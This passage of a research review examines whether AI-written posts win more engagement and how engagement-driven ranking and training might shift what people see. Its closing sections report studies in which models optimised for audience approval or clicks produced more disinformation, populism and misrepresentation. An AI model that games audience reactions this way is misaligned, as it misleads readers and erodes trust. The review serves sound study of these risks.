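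These figures are uncertain despite the large number of readers, because the comparison used only three stories of each kind. Recruiting another thousand readers would not show whether three other human stories would have won. Appel and colleagues avoided this problem by using 200 stories, but students wrote the human ones, and GPT-3.5, which wrote the AI ones, is now very old. Better models may explain the change between 2023 and 2026, but so could the choice of stories.

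Sears and Weisberg also showed 905 other people a human story and an AI story on the same theme and asked them to pick the human one. In one experiment 52% got it right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the other only about 40% did. A group that was guessing would rarely do that badly, so these readers probably noticed some difference and attributed it to the wrong author. They may have assumed that a human wrote the story they liked better. Experience with AI systems helped people identify the human story, but familiarity with fiction didn't.

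PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports a similar result from an informal blind vote. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran the vote among 964 readers, using eight stories by AI and by published authors, including himself. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first. As a group, the voters identified the origin of three stories, misjudged three and could not decide on two. The voters chose to take part, and eight stories is again a very small sample, but these readers cared about the genre and knew that some of the stories were by AI.

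### Why blind readers may favour AI text

The most likely explanation is that AI text is easier to read. Weisberg has suggested that it tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process. People often take ease of reading as a sign of quality, so a story that states its theme outright can seem better than one that leaves it for the reader to work out, particularly to someone who reads it once before answering a questionnaire. Aldous and colleagues found some direct evidence for this explanation in social media posts. Participants rated the AI texts as clearer on Facebook, where their preference for AI texts was strongest. The AI texts also had stronger calls to action (requests to like, comment or share) on all three platforms.

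The same researchers then asked six chatbot personas, built from the survey data, why people chose as they did. The personas praised the AI posts for clarity and the human ones for authenticity. These answers are a language model's guess at what such people might say, so they shouldn't count as readers' reasons.

Another explanation is that models learn to avoid giving offence. Il Foglio quotes Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in the Villanova study, describing the models as a kind of average, accommodating person who can appeal to almost anyone. Writing in this style should rate well on average even if it is nobody's favourite. A strange or difficult story that delights a fifth of its readers and puts off the rest would rate badly on average, but could still find a devoted audience online, where people choose what to follow.

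If readers prefer AI writing because it is easy to read, skilled readers should prefer it less. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes. According to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), experts preferred the human writing when the models had only simple instructions, while many ordinary readers preferred the AI writing. But after the researchers trained the AI on real authors' books, experts often preferred its writing too. So the experts' earlier preference was at least partly a reaction to chatbots' default style, which further training can change.

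### From stated liking to real engagement

People in experiments say they would engage far more than people on platforms do. When Aldous and colleagues asked Facebook users how likely they were to like a post, the median answer was 4 out of 5 for both the human and the AI texts. The human texts came from real posts by AJ+ English, which had 11 million Facebook followers at the time, and those posts had a median of 156 likes. Facebook doesn't show every post to every follower, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

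Exaggeration on this scale would bias the comparison if it affected one text more than the other. This is possible because participants were told to read each post, whereas people scrolling through a feed skip most posts after glancing at the first few words. An AI text that reads well from start to finish could still be worse at getting people to start reading. Showing two versions side by side also draws attention to small differences that someone who saw only one version would not notice.

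A preference for AI text in blind ratings does not necessarily turn into sales. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. The writing itself may not explain the difference, since authors who use AI may also spend less on editing and promotion, and buyers see the cover and reviews before they read a page. The advert experiment in *Collaborating with AI Agents* found a similar mismatch between ratings and clicks.

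The blind comparisons also don't test the effect of repetition. Participants in the Villanova study read a single story, but someone on LinkedIn may see dozens of AI-written posts in a week, and a turn of phrase that seems polished at first can become irritating after many repetitions.

### AI tools in a simulated social network

One experiment came closer to real use by letting people write posts and read and react to each other's. In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) recruited 680 Americans and divided them into groups of five on a discussion site modelled on Reddit. Each group had three ten-minute discussions, on cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for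 starting a conversation.

All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, comments averaged 28.6 words, 52% more than the control group's 18.8. The conversation starters made participation more even and were the only tool that reliably made a comment more likely to get a reply. Many participants said the chat assistant and the suggested replies would make them more willing to join online discussions.

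Participants in the chat and conversation-starter groups rated each other's comments as less informative and lower in quality than the control group did. Dislikes rose with every tool, although suggested replies also drew more "love" reactions. None of the tools improved readers' overall impression. A platform that measures engagement by adding up comments, replies and reactions of every kind could therefore see an increase even as people thought less of what they were reading.

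The experiment can't show how much readers were reacting to the text itself rather than to suspected AI use. Nobody told them which comments involved AI, but everyone in a treatment group had an AI tool and could guess that the others did too. On average, participants in those groups believed that 38% to 44% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in the control group. Møller and colleagues found that direct copying was fairly rare in the chat groups, where only 13% to 16% of comments overlapped with the assistant's wording. So participants may have given lower ratings to comments that people had mostly written themselves, either because the assistant had made the comments wordier or because participants suspected AI use.

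### The cost of an AI label

In the Copenhagen Business School research that Sørensen describes, Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer ran two online experiments with almost 700 participants. They labelled the same posts as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table shows how many percentage points emotional engagement fell compared with the human label.

| Type of post | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
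|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a personal moment | 24 | 46 |
| Rational, such as product information | 13 | 27 |

For emotional posts, showing the label only after people had seen the content reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced posts by about 13 points. It made no difference for fully AI-generated ones. Wessel suggests that people may feel deceived when they learn afterward that no person was behind a post, whereas an enhanced post still clearly has a human contribution.

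These penalties are far larger than the 3% in the Villanova study, though the studies measured different outcomes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. People probably also want different things from a story, which can stand on its own, than from a post about somebody's sunset, which is partly a way of keeping up with that person. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) studied TikTok before and after it required creators to disclose AI-generated content, and added a series of experiments. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

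In the final version of the research, which includes eight preregistered experiments, Carney and colleagues examined why disclosure reduced engagement. They found that viewers felt a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond a follower has with a creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the drop. Disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss. This fits the low engagement that Kolsquare found for influencers' AI posts.

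A similar penalty appears in fiction. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made contemporary stories less absorbing but had no such effect on science fiction, where readers may find a machine author more fitting. Appel and colleagues estimated the drop at about 0.45 standard deviations, so the average reader who thought the author was human was more absorbed than about 67% of those who thought it was an AI. Justin Berg and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants (PsyPost). The bias persisted (Michigan Ross, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*) and also applied to writing that was only partly by AI.

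People's behaviour towards labelled content is less consistent. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people received part of a short story, labelled as human or AI, and the study measured how much money and work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their ratings, but they offered as much money and time for the ending as people who believed a human wrote it (Johnson, 2025, *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*). *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels also made no difference to how much AI-written arguments for public policies persuaded 1,601 Americans. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* (2026) cites two further studies from 2025 in which labels had little effect on engagement.

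Abel and Johnson's result need not contradict Carney's. Someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends regardless of the label, but a slight loss of interest is enough to make someone scrolling through TikTok swipe to the next video. Labels also affect people only if they are seen. Experiments put them where participants can't miss them, while many platforms make them discreet. Sørensen reports that, by Wessel's reading of Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. A 46-point penalty among people who notice a label is weak evidence of how people respond to a post whose label almost nobody notices.

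### Disclosure rules in the European Union

AI labels should become more common in Europe, though mainly for images, audio and video. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but, as COBALT notes, did not change that date.

Companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. The Digital Omnibus gave systems that were on the market before August a grace period until 2 December 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Those who publish the content, whom the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes, and Net Influencer points out that this duty never had a grace period. The duty is lighter for work that is clearly artistic, satirical or fictional. Fines for breaking the transparency rules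 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL. Nobody has to label content they published before the rules applied.

The duty to disclose AI-written text is much narrower. It covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the European Commission describes it as applying where there is no human review or editorial control. It usually wouldn't cover a career-advice post on LinkedIn or a short story. A newspaper article drafted by an AI would also be exempt if an editor checked it and took responsibility for it. Readers in Europe will therefore continue to see most AI-written text without a label, much as they would in a blind comparison.

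For pictures and video, the effect on engagement depends largely on what platforms do with the marks. Sørensen reports that TikTok already applies some labels automatically and is testing controls over how much AI content users see, and that YouTube announced more prominent labels in May 2026. If visible labels reduce engagement as much as the Copenhagen and TikTok studies suggest, they could cancel any advantage that synthetic images and videos have. They would also give creators a reason to hide their use of AI, or to stay just outside the definition of a deepfake. Where enforcement is weak, unlabelled AI content would benefit most from engagement, because it would keep its appeal and avoid the penalty.

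## How an engagement advantage changes what is posted and seen

Selection pressure is the tendency of whatever gets more engagement to take up a growing share of what people post and see. It can act through ranking, because many platforms show a post to more people when its first viewers react to it, and through copying, when authors write more of what did well. Both increase the share of synthetic posts only if those posts get more engagement than human ones. Synthetic content can also spread because it is cheap to produce. If a company can make fifty posts for what one used to cost, synthetic content will spread even if readers like each post slightly less.

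### How a small advantage compounds

Wu and colleagues estimate that posts at the top of the AI scale get 1.16 times the engagement of posts at the bottom. Suppose that 40% of posts are synthetic and that each gets 1.16 units of engagement for every unit a human post gets. Out of every 100 posts, the synthetic ones then collect 40 × 1.16 = 46.4 units and the human ones collect 60, so the synthetic share of engagement is 46.4/106.4, or 43.6%.

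If a platform then divided the next round of views in proportion to engagement, and did the same in every later round, the odds of a post being synthetic would multiply by 1.16 each time:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times a^n$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting share, $a$ is the engagement ratio and $n$ is the number of rounds. The odds start at 40/60, or 0.67, and reach 2.94 after ten rounds, which is a share of 75%. Other estimates of the ratio give very different results.

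| Ratio | Where it comes from | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | LinkedIn, same author | 43.6% | 75% |
| 1.09 | LinkedIn, all authors, adjusted for followers and date | 42.1% | 61% |
| 1.03 | LinkedIn, same author, equal length and links | 40.7% | 47% |
| 0.88 | LinkedIn, all authors, unadjusted | 37.0% | 16% |
| 0.80 | Instagram and TikTok, same author (Kolsquare) | 34.8% | 7% |

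The all-authors row applies to ranking, and the same-author row applies to someone deciding whether to use AI again. The two channels could work against each other on one platform. Authors could turn to AI because it gets them more engagement than their own earlier posts did, while the ranking favours people who rarely use it.

These figures are not forecasts. The formula assumes that views follow engagement exactly, but feeds also depend on whom people follow and how recent a post is. It keeps the ratio fixed for ten rounds and ignores new authors, changes in cost and any response by the platform. Nobody knows how long a round lasts, though it might be hours for a ranking system and months for an author's habits. The measured ratio may already include some extra exposure from ranking, in which case the formula counts that exposure twice.

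Most posts differ by much less than the full AI scale, so 1.16 is also too high for them, and the row for 1.03 is more realistic.

### Why thresholds matter more than averages

Trending pages, lists of top posts and some training datasets include only content that passes a threshold of popularity. A threshold can magnify a small difference in averages. Suppose the engagement of human posts follows a normal distribution and only the top 1% pass, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. If synthetic posts have the same spread but an average 0.1 standard deviations higher, the threshold is only 2.23 standard deviations above their average, so 1.3% of them pass, which makes them 1.3 times as likely to pass as human posts.

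The effect grows as the threshold gets stricter. The same shift puts 1.2 times as many synthetic posts in the top 10% and 1.4 times as many in the top 0.1%. If the threshold lets 90% of posts through, the difference is only about 2%.

LinkedIn's figures allow a rough check. The median post in Wu and colleagues' data had 76 reactions and comments, and the top 1% began at 5,074. If the logarithm of engagement is normally distributed, those two numbers imply a standard deviation of about 1.8. They also imply an average of about 390, close to the actual 373, so the assumption fits fairly well. On this scale the full same-author advantage is only 0.08 standard deviations, but it would put about 25% more posts above that 1% cutoff.

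This calculation depends heavily on engagement varying as much among synthetic posts as among human ones. If the spread were 10% smaller for synthetic posts, only about 0.7% of them would reach the top 1%, despite their higher average. A reduction of just over 4% would cancel their advantage in reaching the top 1%. This could plausibly happen if nearly everyone finds AI writing agreeable but few find it thrilling. The raw counts on LinkedIn and the viral AI images on X don't suggest a shortage of very popular AI posts, though people may share a fake picture for reasons that don't apply to career advice.

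### Do authors copy what works?

Rewards change what some people post. For *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users over two months. The recipients then wrote longer and more frequent posts, especially if they were new to the community. Their new posts also stayed closer to what they had posted before. Somebody whose AI-written post does well might respond similarly, although a Gold Award is rarer and more noticeable than a few extra likes.

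A minority of users seems to account for most of the response to ordinary engagement. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* used a field experiment on Twitter to estimate how individual users responded to additional engagement. Most didn't significantly change their behaviour, but some posted much more and spent much more time on the platform. This minority could still have a large effect on the feed if its members write a large share of the posts.

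Financial incentives have stronger effects. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned writers at a Kenyan news outlet to contracts that paid per click or per article. Writers paid per click got three times as many views per article and published 74% fewer articles. They also shifted from local news towards politics that would attract attention. Output fell because writers had to trade the number of articles against the effort they put into each one, and a tool that made writing easier could weaken that trade-off.

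Rewards for attention can also change how writers treat a given subject. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) varied how strongly freelance professionals were rewarded for attracting attention to scientific findings. Stronger incentives led them to pass on significantly less information but did not increase the amount of false information.

Most people on LinkedIn post too little to learn from their own likes which text works, though an advertiser with thousands of clicks can learn this. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that two posts by the same author often differ in engagement by a factor of two or more for reasons unrelated to AI. With that much variation, an author would need roughly 300 posts written with AI and 300 without it to see a 16% difference clearly. The authors they followed over time had a median of seven posts in total.

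Authors are therefore more likely to copy other people's successes or follow advice. In Egypt Independent's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), a syndicated CNN story, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, describes users who write perfect bulleted lists with a hook at the top because LinkedIn advisers told them to. This kind of copying is imprecise, because a style can spread when people believe it works, whether or not it does. In Wu and colleagues' data, posts with more bulleted lines got slightly less engagement than the same author's other posts of similar length, and so did posts that ended with a question.

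### Volume without an advantage

Doubling the number of synthetic posts would raise their share from 40% to 57% at once. A 16% engagement advantage would need nearly five rounds of the calculation above to do the same. Posting more also makes it more likely that at least one post goes viral. If each post has an independent 1% chance of going viral, an author has about a 10% chance of at least one viral post in ten, and about a 40% chance in fifty. 404 Media, a technology news site, has described AI content as "brute forcing" social media algorithms.

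AI-generated books can become common even if readers don't prefer them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) explains that hundreds of producers can now cheaply draft and list novels, mostly through Amazon's self-publishing service. Many don't disclose that they use AI, and buyers can't easily tell from the short previews. These books sell less well, but a low cost per title can make up for the weaker sales.

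Most web pages don't compete for likes, so the open web is another useful comparison. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It flagged 1.1% of .com pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT, which is roughly its false alarm rate. By the first half of 2026, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Social media engagement can't explain much of that growth. But commercial sites compete for search traffic, so readers' choices may still have played some part.

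In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, more than a third did. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that those pages aren't a random subset of the web.

### How much of the feed AI writes

The largest counts of AI-generated posts on social media come from Pangram and GPTZero, two companies that sell AI detectors. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports Pangram's count, which covers 1,002,627 posts of more than 50 words that users of its browser extension scrolled past between April and June 2026. Pangram classed 13.8% of all these posts, and 25.7% of those over 250 words, as fully AI-generated. Cui reports GPTZero's count, which covers 43 million posts from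 February to October 2026. From July onwards, GPTZero flagged 18% of posts on five social networks as AI. The Pangram figures by platform and length come from a table that The Decoder reproduced.

| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, July–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
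| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

The two companies' estimates broadly agree where they overlap, but both companies have a commercial interest in showing that AI text is common, and both sampled people who had installed a tool to detect it. These people may follow unusual accounts, and Pangram's users also had to opt in to sharing their data. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has disputed detection firms' estimates. The difference between 13.8% and 18% doesn't show growth, because the companies covered different platforms.

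Both counts also measure what people saw after ranking, which may differ from what authors posted. A direct test of ranking's effect would compare what was posted with what was seen on the same platform at the same time. Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn sample can't be paired with Pangram's for this test, because it ended before Pangram's began and used a different detector.

Reddit matters here because developers use its votes to select training text. Spero reports that 98.1% of Reddit replies were human-written, while 11.6% of opening posts were AI-generated. Opening posts were still more than five times as likely to be AI-generated when Pangram compared items of similar length, so length does not explain the gap. A dataset built from Reddit replies would therefore contain much less AI text than one built from opening posts.

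### Engagement that bots create

Bots can also increase engagement with posts that people write. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2026), in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, studied CommentRobot, a chatbot that the Chinese social network Weibo runs to comment on users' posts. They analysed more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024, focusing on the first time the bot commented on a user's post. Posts that received a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025).

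The bot often favoured less active users, although active users gained more from its comments. The researchers used statistical methods to adjust for how the bot selected posts, because a simple comparison would be misleading if it picked posts that were going to do well anyway. An online experiment with 348 active Weibo users supported the result. Users who received the bot's comments did not become more active afterwards, so the bot increased reactions without increasing the number of posts.

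Much of the extra engagement came from people talking to one another, which makes it difficult to remove from the data. A platform could delete every bot comment and still keep the human likes and replies those comments had prompted. A developer who used engagement counts to choose training text would be relying partly on where bots had commented.

Other bots may not have an effect of the same size. CommentRobot belongs to the platform, and Gao and colleagues attribute its effect partly to its identity and partly to its relevant comments. It is also well known, with more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025, according to *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025). An anonymous account that leaves generic praise under a LinkedIn post might have no such effect on readers, although its comment would still raise the post's comment count.

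### Demotion and fatigue

Platforms can reverse selection pressure by showing synthetic posts to fewer people. LinkedIn has gone furthest with text. In 2026 it began showing posts it considers generic AI writing mostly to the author's own network. By October, it had a team made up largely of former journalists and social media experts helping to train its AI model to recognise authentic and useful posts, according to Egypt Independent. It also had staff advising prominent users on how to sound more human.

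LinkedIn says that views of posts it classifies as AI slop fell by 40% within a few weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). A cut of that size across all synthetic posts would outweigh the engagement advantage, turning a ratio of 1.16 into 0.70 and reducing a 40% share to 32% in one round. But the cut applies only to posts that LinkedIn flags, and LinkedIn misses many synthetic posts. LinkedIn's own classifier also determines which posts count as slop, so measured views of slop would fall even if authors only learned to avoid the features that trigger it.

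Demoting recognisable AI text would create another kind of selection pressure, one that rewards AI text that is hard to recognise. It may also demote posts by careful human writers. The company said it correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests, but The Decoder notes that the company gave no figures on how often it wrongly flags legitimate posts.

In November, LinkedIn extended the approach to comments. It now ranks suspected AI comments lower and notifies authors only of comments it considers high-quality. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that views of slop comments fell by more than 20% in tests. This should weaken the effect of bots on what people read, but the comments stay on the platform, so a dataset that counts comments would still include them.

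Many platforms also demote engagement bait, such as explicit requests to comment or share. Facebook announced a policy against it in 2017. On LinkedIn, demoting such requests would do little to remove the AI advantage, because that advantage is mainly associated with longer posts and the absence of links. A platform can't sensibly penalize posts for being longer.

Platforms need different measures against content that is cheap to produce. Rogelberg reports that Spotify said in July it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs over the previous year. Digg, a link-sharing site, was less successful. It closed its app and laid off staff in March after automated accounts overwhelmed it.

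Readers may be tiring of AI posts too. People clicked LinkedIn's slop button more than a million times in its first two weeks. LinkedIn has 1.3 billion registered users, so that is fewer than one click per thousand users, and some people click a new button out of curiosity. Annoyance also affects ranking less if people who dislike a post scroll past it, because a count of likes and comments doesn't include them.

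### As the style becomes common

The advantage could shrink as more people use AI. A polished, well-organised post stands out when most others are hurried, but much less when half the feed looks the same. Readers also have limited time, so if everyone writes longer posts, they can't all gain from the extra length.

The earlier calculation would give a different result if the engagement ratio changed as AI posts spread. Suppose the advantage is 16% when AI posts have a 40% share, falls steadily as the share grows, and disappears at 60%. After ten rounds the share would be 58% instead of 75%, and it would then level off at 60%. If the advantage disappeared at 45%, the share would rise by only five percentage points. Nobody has measured how the advantage changes with the share, so the levelling-off point is unknown.

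Roth says that authors run posts through Claude or Gemini, see them do badly and ask LinkedIn's team why. His account fits a shrinking advantage, but authors whose AI-written posts did well had no reason to ask. By then LinkedIn was also reducing the reach of such posts, so their poor results may be weak evidence of readers' tastes.

The style of AI-generated text keeps changing, which could preserve its engagement advantage, because readers who learn to spot one habit may not notice the next. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 a year later. It was still 26 in early 2026, even though the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship had risen from 3.8% to 9.4% over those last two years. Newer models may use these words less,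 or people may edit them out. Em dashes, meanwhile, rose from 5 to 11 per 10,000 words.

Repeating the same-author comparison for each month of 2026 would show whether the engagement advantage on LinkedIn has fallen. To tell whether readers are tired of AI writing or LinkedIn is showing it to fewer people, researchers would also need to know how many people saw each post. Reader fatigue should lower reactions per view. If LinkedIn is only showing the posts to fewer people, views should fall while reactions per view stay about the same.

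## When engagement and considered judgement disagree

An engagement count records that people reacted but not why. Someone might read that the local hospital is closing, reply angrily, and then learn that the post is about another town. Their comment and minute of viewing time still count as engagement, even though they would have scrolled past had they known. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of reaction. These included replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, both of which people can do while wishing they had never seen it.

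Isolated mistakes like this would mostly cancel out over thousands of users. The third premise requires errors that many people make in the same direction, and some are easy to imagine. Angry readers may reply before considering whether a post deserves a reply. Users may enjoy being agreed with and give a thumbs-up before bad advice does them any harm. Readers also can't mark down a false claim they have no way to check. The discussion-site experiment by Møller and colleagues found a mild version of the mismatch, in which AI conversation starters brought more replies to comments that participants rated as less informative.

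### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured the gap in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the site's ranking would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then viewed the tweets one at a time, in mixed order, and reported what the author of each seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

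The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Overall, people still wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones. They wanted the ranked tweets less only when the tweets were political. So the audit contradicts the general claim that engagement selects what people don't want, but supports that claim for political tweets.

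Even overall, engagement was an unimpressive proxy for users' considered judgement. Twitter had a large amount of data on what each person reacted to, yet users rated its selection as barely better than the latest posts from people they followed. That is a demanding comparison, because users had already chosen whom to follow.

The audit covers only the top of individual feeds, so it can't show whether the most popular posts on the whole site were the ones people would endorse least. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. ChatGPT had been out for less than three months when the study began, so very few of the tweets can have been written by AI. If AI-written posts draw their extra engagement from length and tidy organisation, as on LinkedIn, they may not share the problem of angry political tweets.

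### The case for trusting clicks

An older view in economics is that people's choices reveal what they want better than their answers do. Reading a post takes time, whereas claiming to dislike it in a survey takes little effort and may make a person look good. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that in Twitter's randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. People who disliked the ranking could also turn it off. Abel and Johnson's short-story experiment fits this view too, since an AI label lowered readers' ratings but not what they would pay for the ending.

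*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that paid annotators who rate answers for training follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so their ratings reflect what researchers think users should want. A heart that a user gives a chatbot's answer unprompted may better reflect what that user wants.

The Twitter audit partly tests whether survey answers are merely polite. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person said they wanted and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement feed, the re-sorted feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. People trying to look respectable should have rejected both kinds, so the answers seem candid. They are also a reason not to treat a survey as considered judgement, because people can sincerely want more insults aimed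 at their opponents, and a feed built on such answers could show them fewer opposing views.

Time on the site is also ambiguous, since someone can spend an evening on a good conversation or on an argument they can't walk away from. Han and colleagues compared new users' quick reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's answers with whether those users were still active in their second week. When the share of answers that got a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who leave hearts may simply be keener from the start, but the reactions probably contain some information about lasting satisfaction.

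Both sides can therefore be partly right. Engagement can be informative on average but misleading when content involves political anger, flattery or claims that nobody checks. How much these exceptions matter depends on how developers use the signal.

### Moloch's Bargain

A model trained on audience reactions can write new posts to draw those reactions, while a ranking system can only choose among existing posts. The model therefore has more opportunity to exploit any gap between what people react to and what they would endorse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

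For the social media task, a model wrote two posts about the same article. Twenty readers, each simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from a different character description, read both posts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one post. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to imitate the post most readers chose and the reasoning it had produced before writing that post. Text feedback did the same, but also trained it to predict what each reader had thought about the two posts. Training used 1,024 articles and went through the data once.

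On 1,024 new articles, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, and Llama won 52.4%. Another AI model, GPT-4o, compared each post with its article and flagged misconduct. The table shows the percentage of messages flagged before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the relative change when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories.

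| Flagged behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Qwen, second audience | Llama, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 | +6% | +47% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 | +22% | +17% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 | +8% | +2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 | −4% | +2% |
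| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 | +77% | −3% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's change in the bottom row. Qwen's flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. El and Zou report an average rise of 71% across both models and both training methods, but they averaged the percentage changes, and Qwen's is so large partly because it started from such a low rate. If we average the rates instead, disinformation in posts rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of 11%.

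The mixed result makes sense because readers chose between two posts without reading the article, so invented details went unpenalized but didn't necessarily win votes. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and Qwen or Llama trained with text feedback put the number at 80. Readers had no obvious reason to prefer the higher figure. Some of the added errors may come from training a model on its own writing, whichever posts the readers chose. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen posts would show how many.

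Populism rose more consistently, for both models and with both audiences, as did misrepresentation in sales pitches. Readers can see populist language and confident product claims, and can reward them directly. But the sales figures don't fit the idea of a bargain very well, because Qwen's trained version made a few more false claims and gained no real advantage, winning only 50.5% of its sales contests. It is also debatable whether populism is misconduct, since some voters would endorse it on reflection.

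AI models acted as both the audience and the judge, and either could be unreliable. El and Zou checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand for each behaviour, and for disinformation in posts the judge was right in 18. This check supports the judge's verdicts on clear cases but is weak evidence about rare ones. If the judge, GPT-4o, wrongly flagged 1% of accurate posts, these errors would account for about ten of Qwen's original 17 flagged posts.

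The one test with a human audience covered sales. People compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. The test didn't measure whether people would also reward falsehoods, and El and Zou note that real users can use outside knowledge to penalise false claims.

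### Clicks as the reward for writing adverts

Meta trained AdLlama, a model that writes adverts, using clicks from a real audience. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a model trained only to imitate good examples, randomly assigning 34,849 American advertisers on Facebook to one or the other for ten weeks in early 2024. The click-through rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for the rest, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 13%).

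Advertisers seemed to like the results too. Those with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their adverts, though no more adverts in total. But the researchers analysed only clicks, views and the number of adverts, so the experiment can't show whether the extra clicks led to purchases or whether the new texts oversold the products.

The optimisation was also fairly mild. AdLlama was trained on a fixed record of past adverts written by people, and an advertiser had to approve each text before it ran. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeatedly feeding the results of the model's own adverts back into training. This would help it find new ways to get clicks, including any that work by misleading people.

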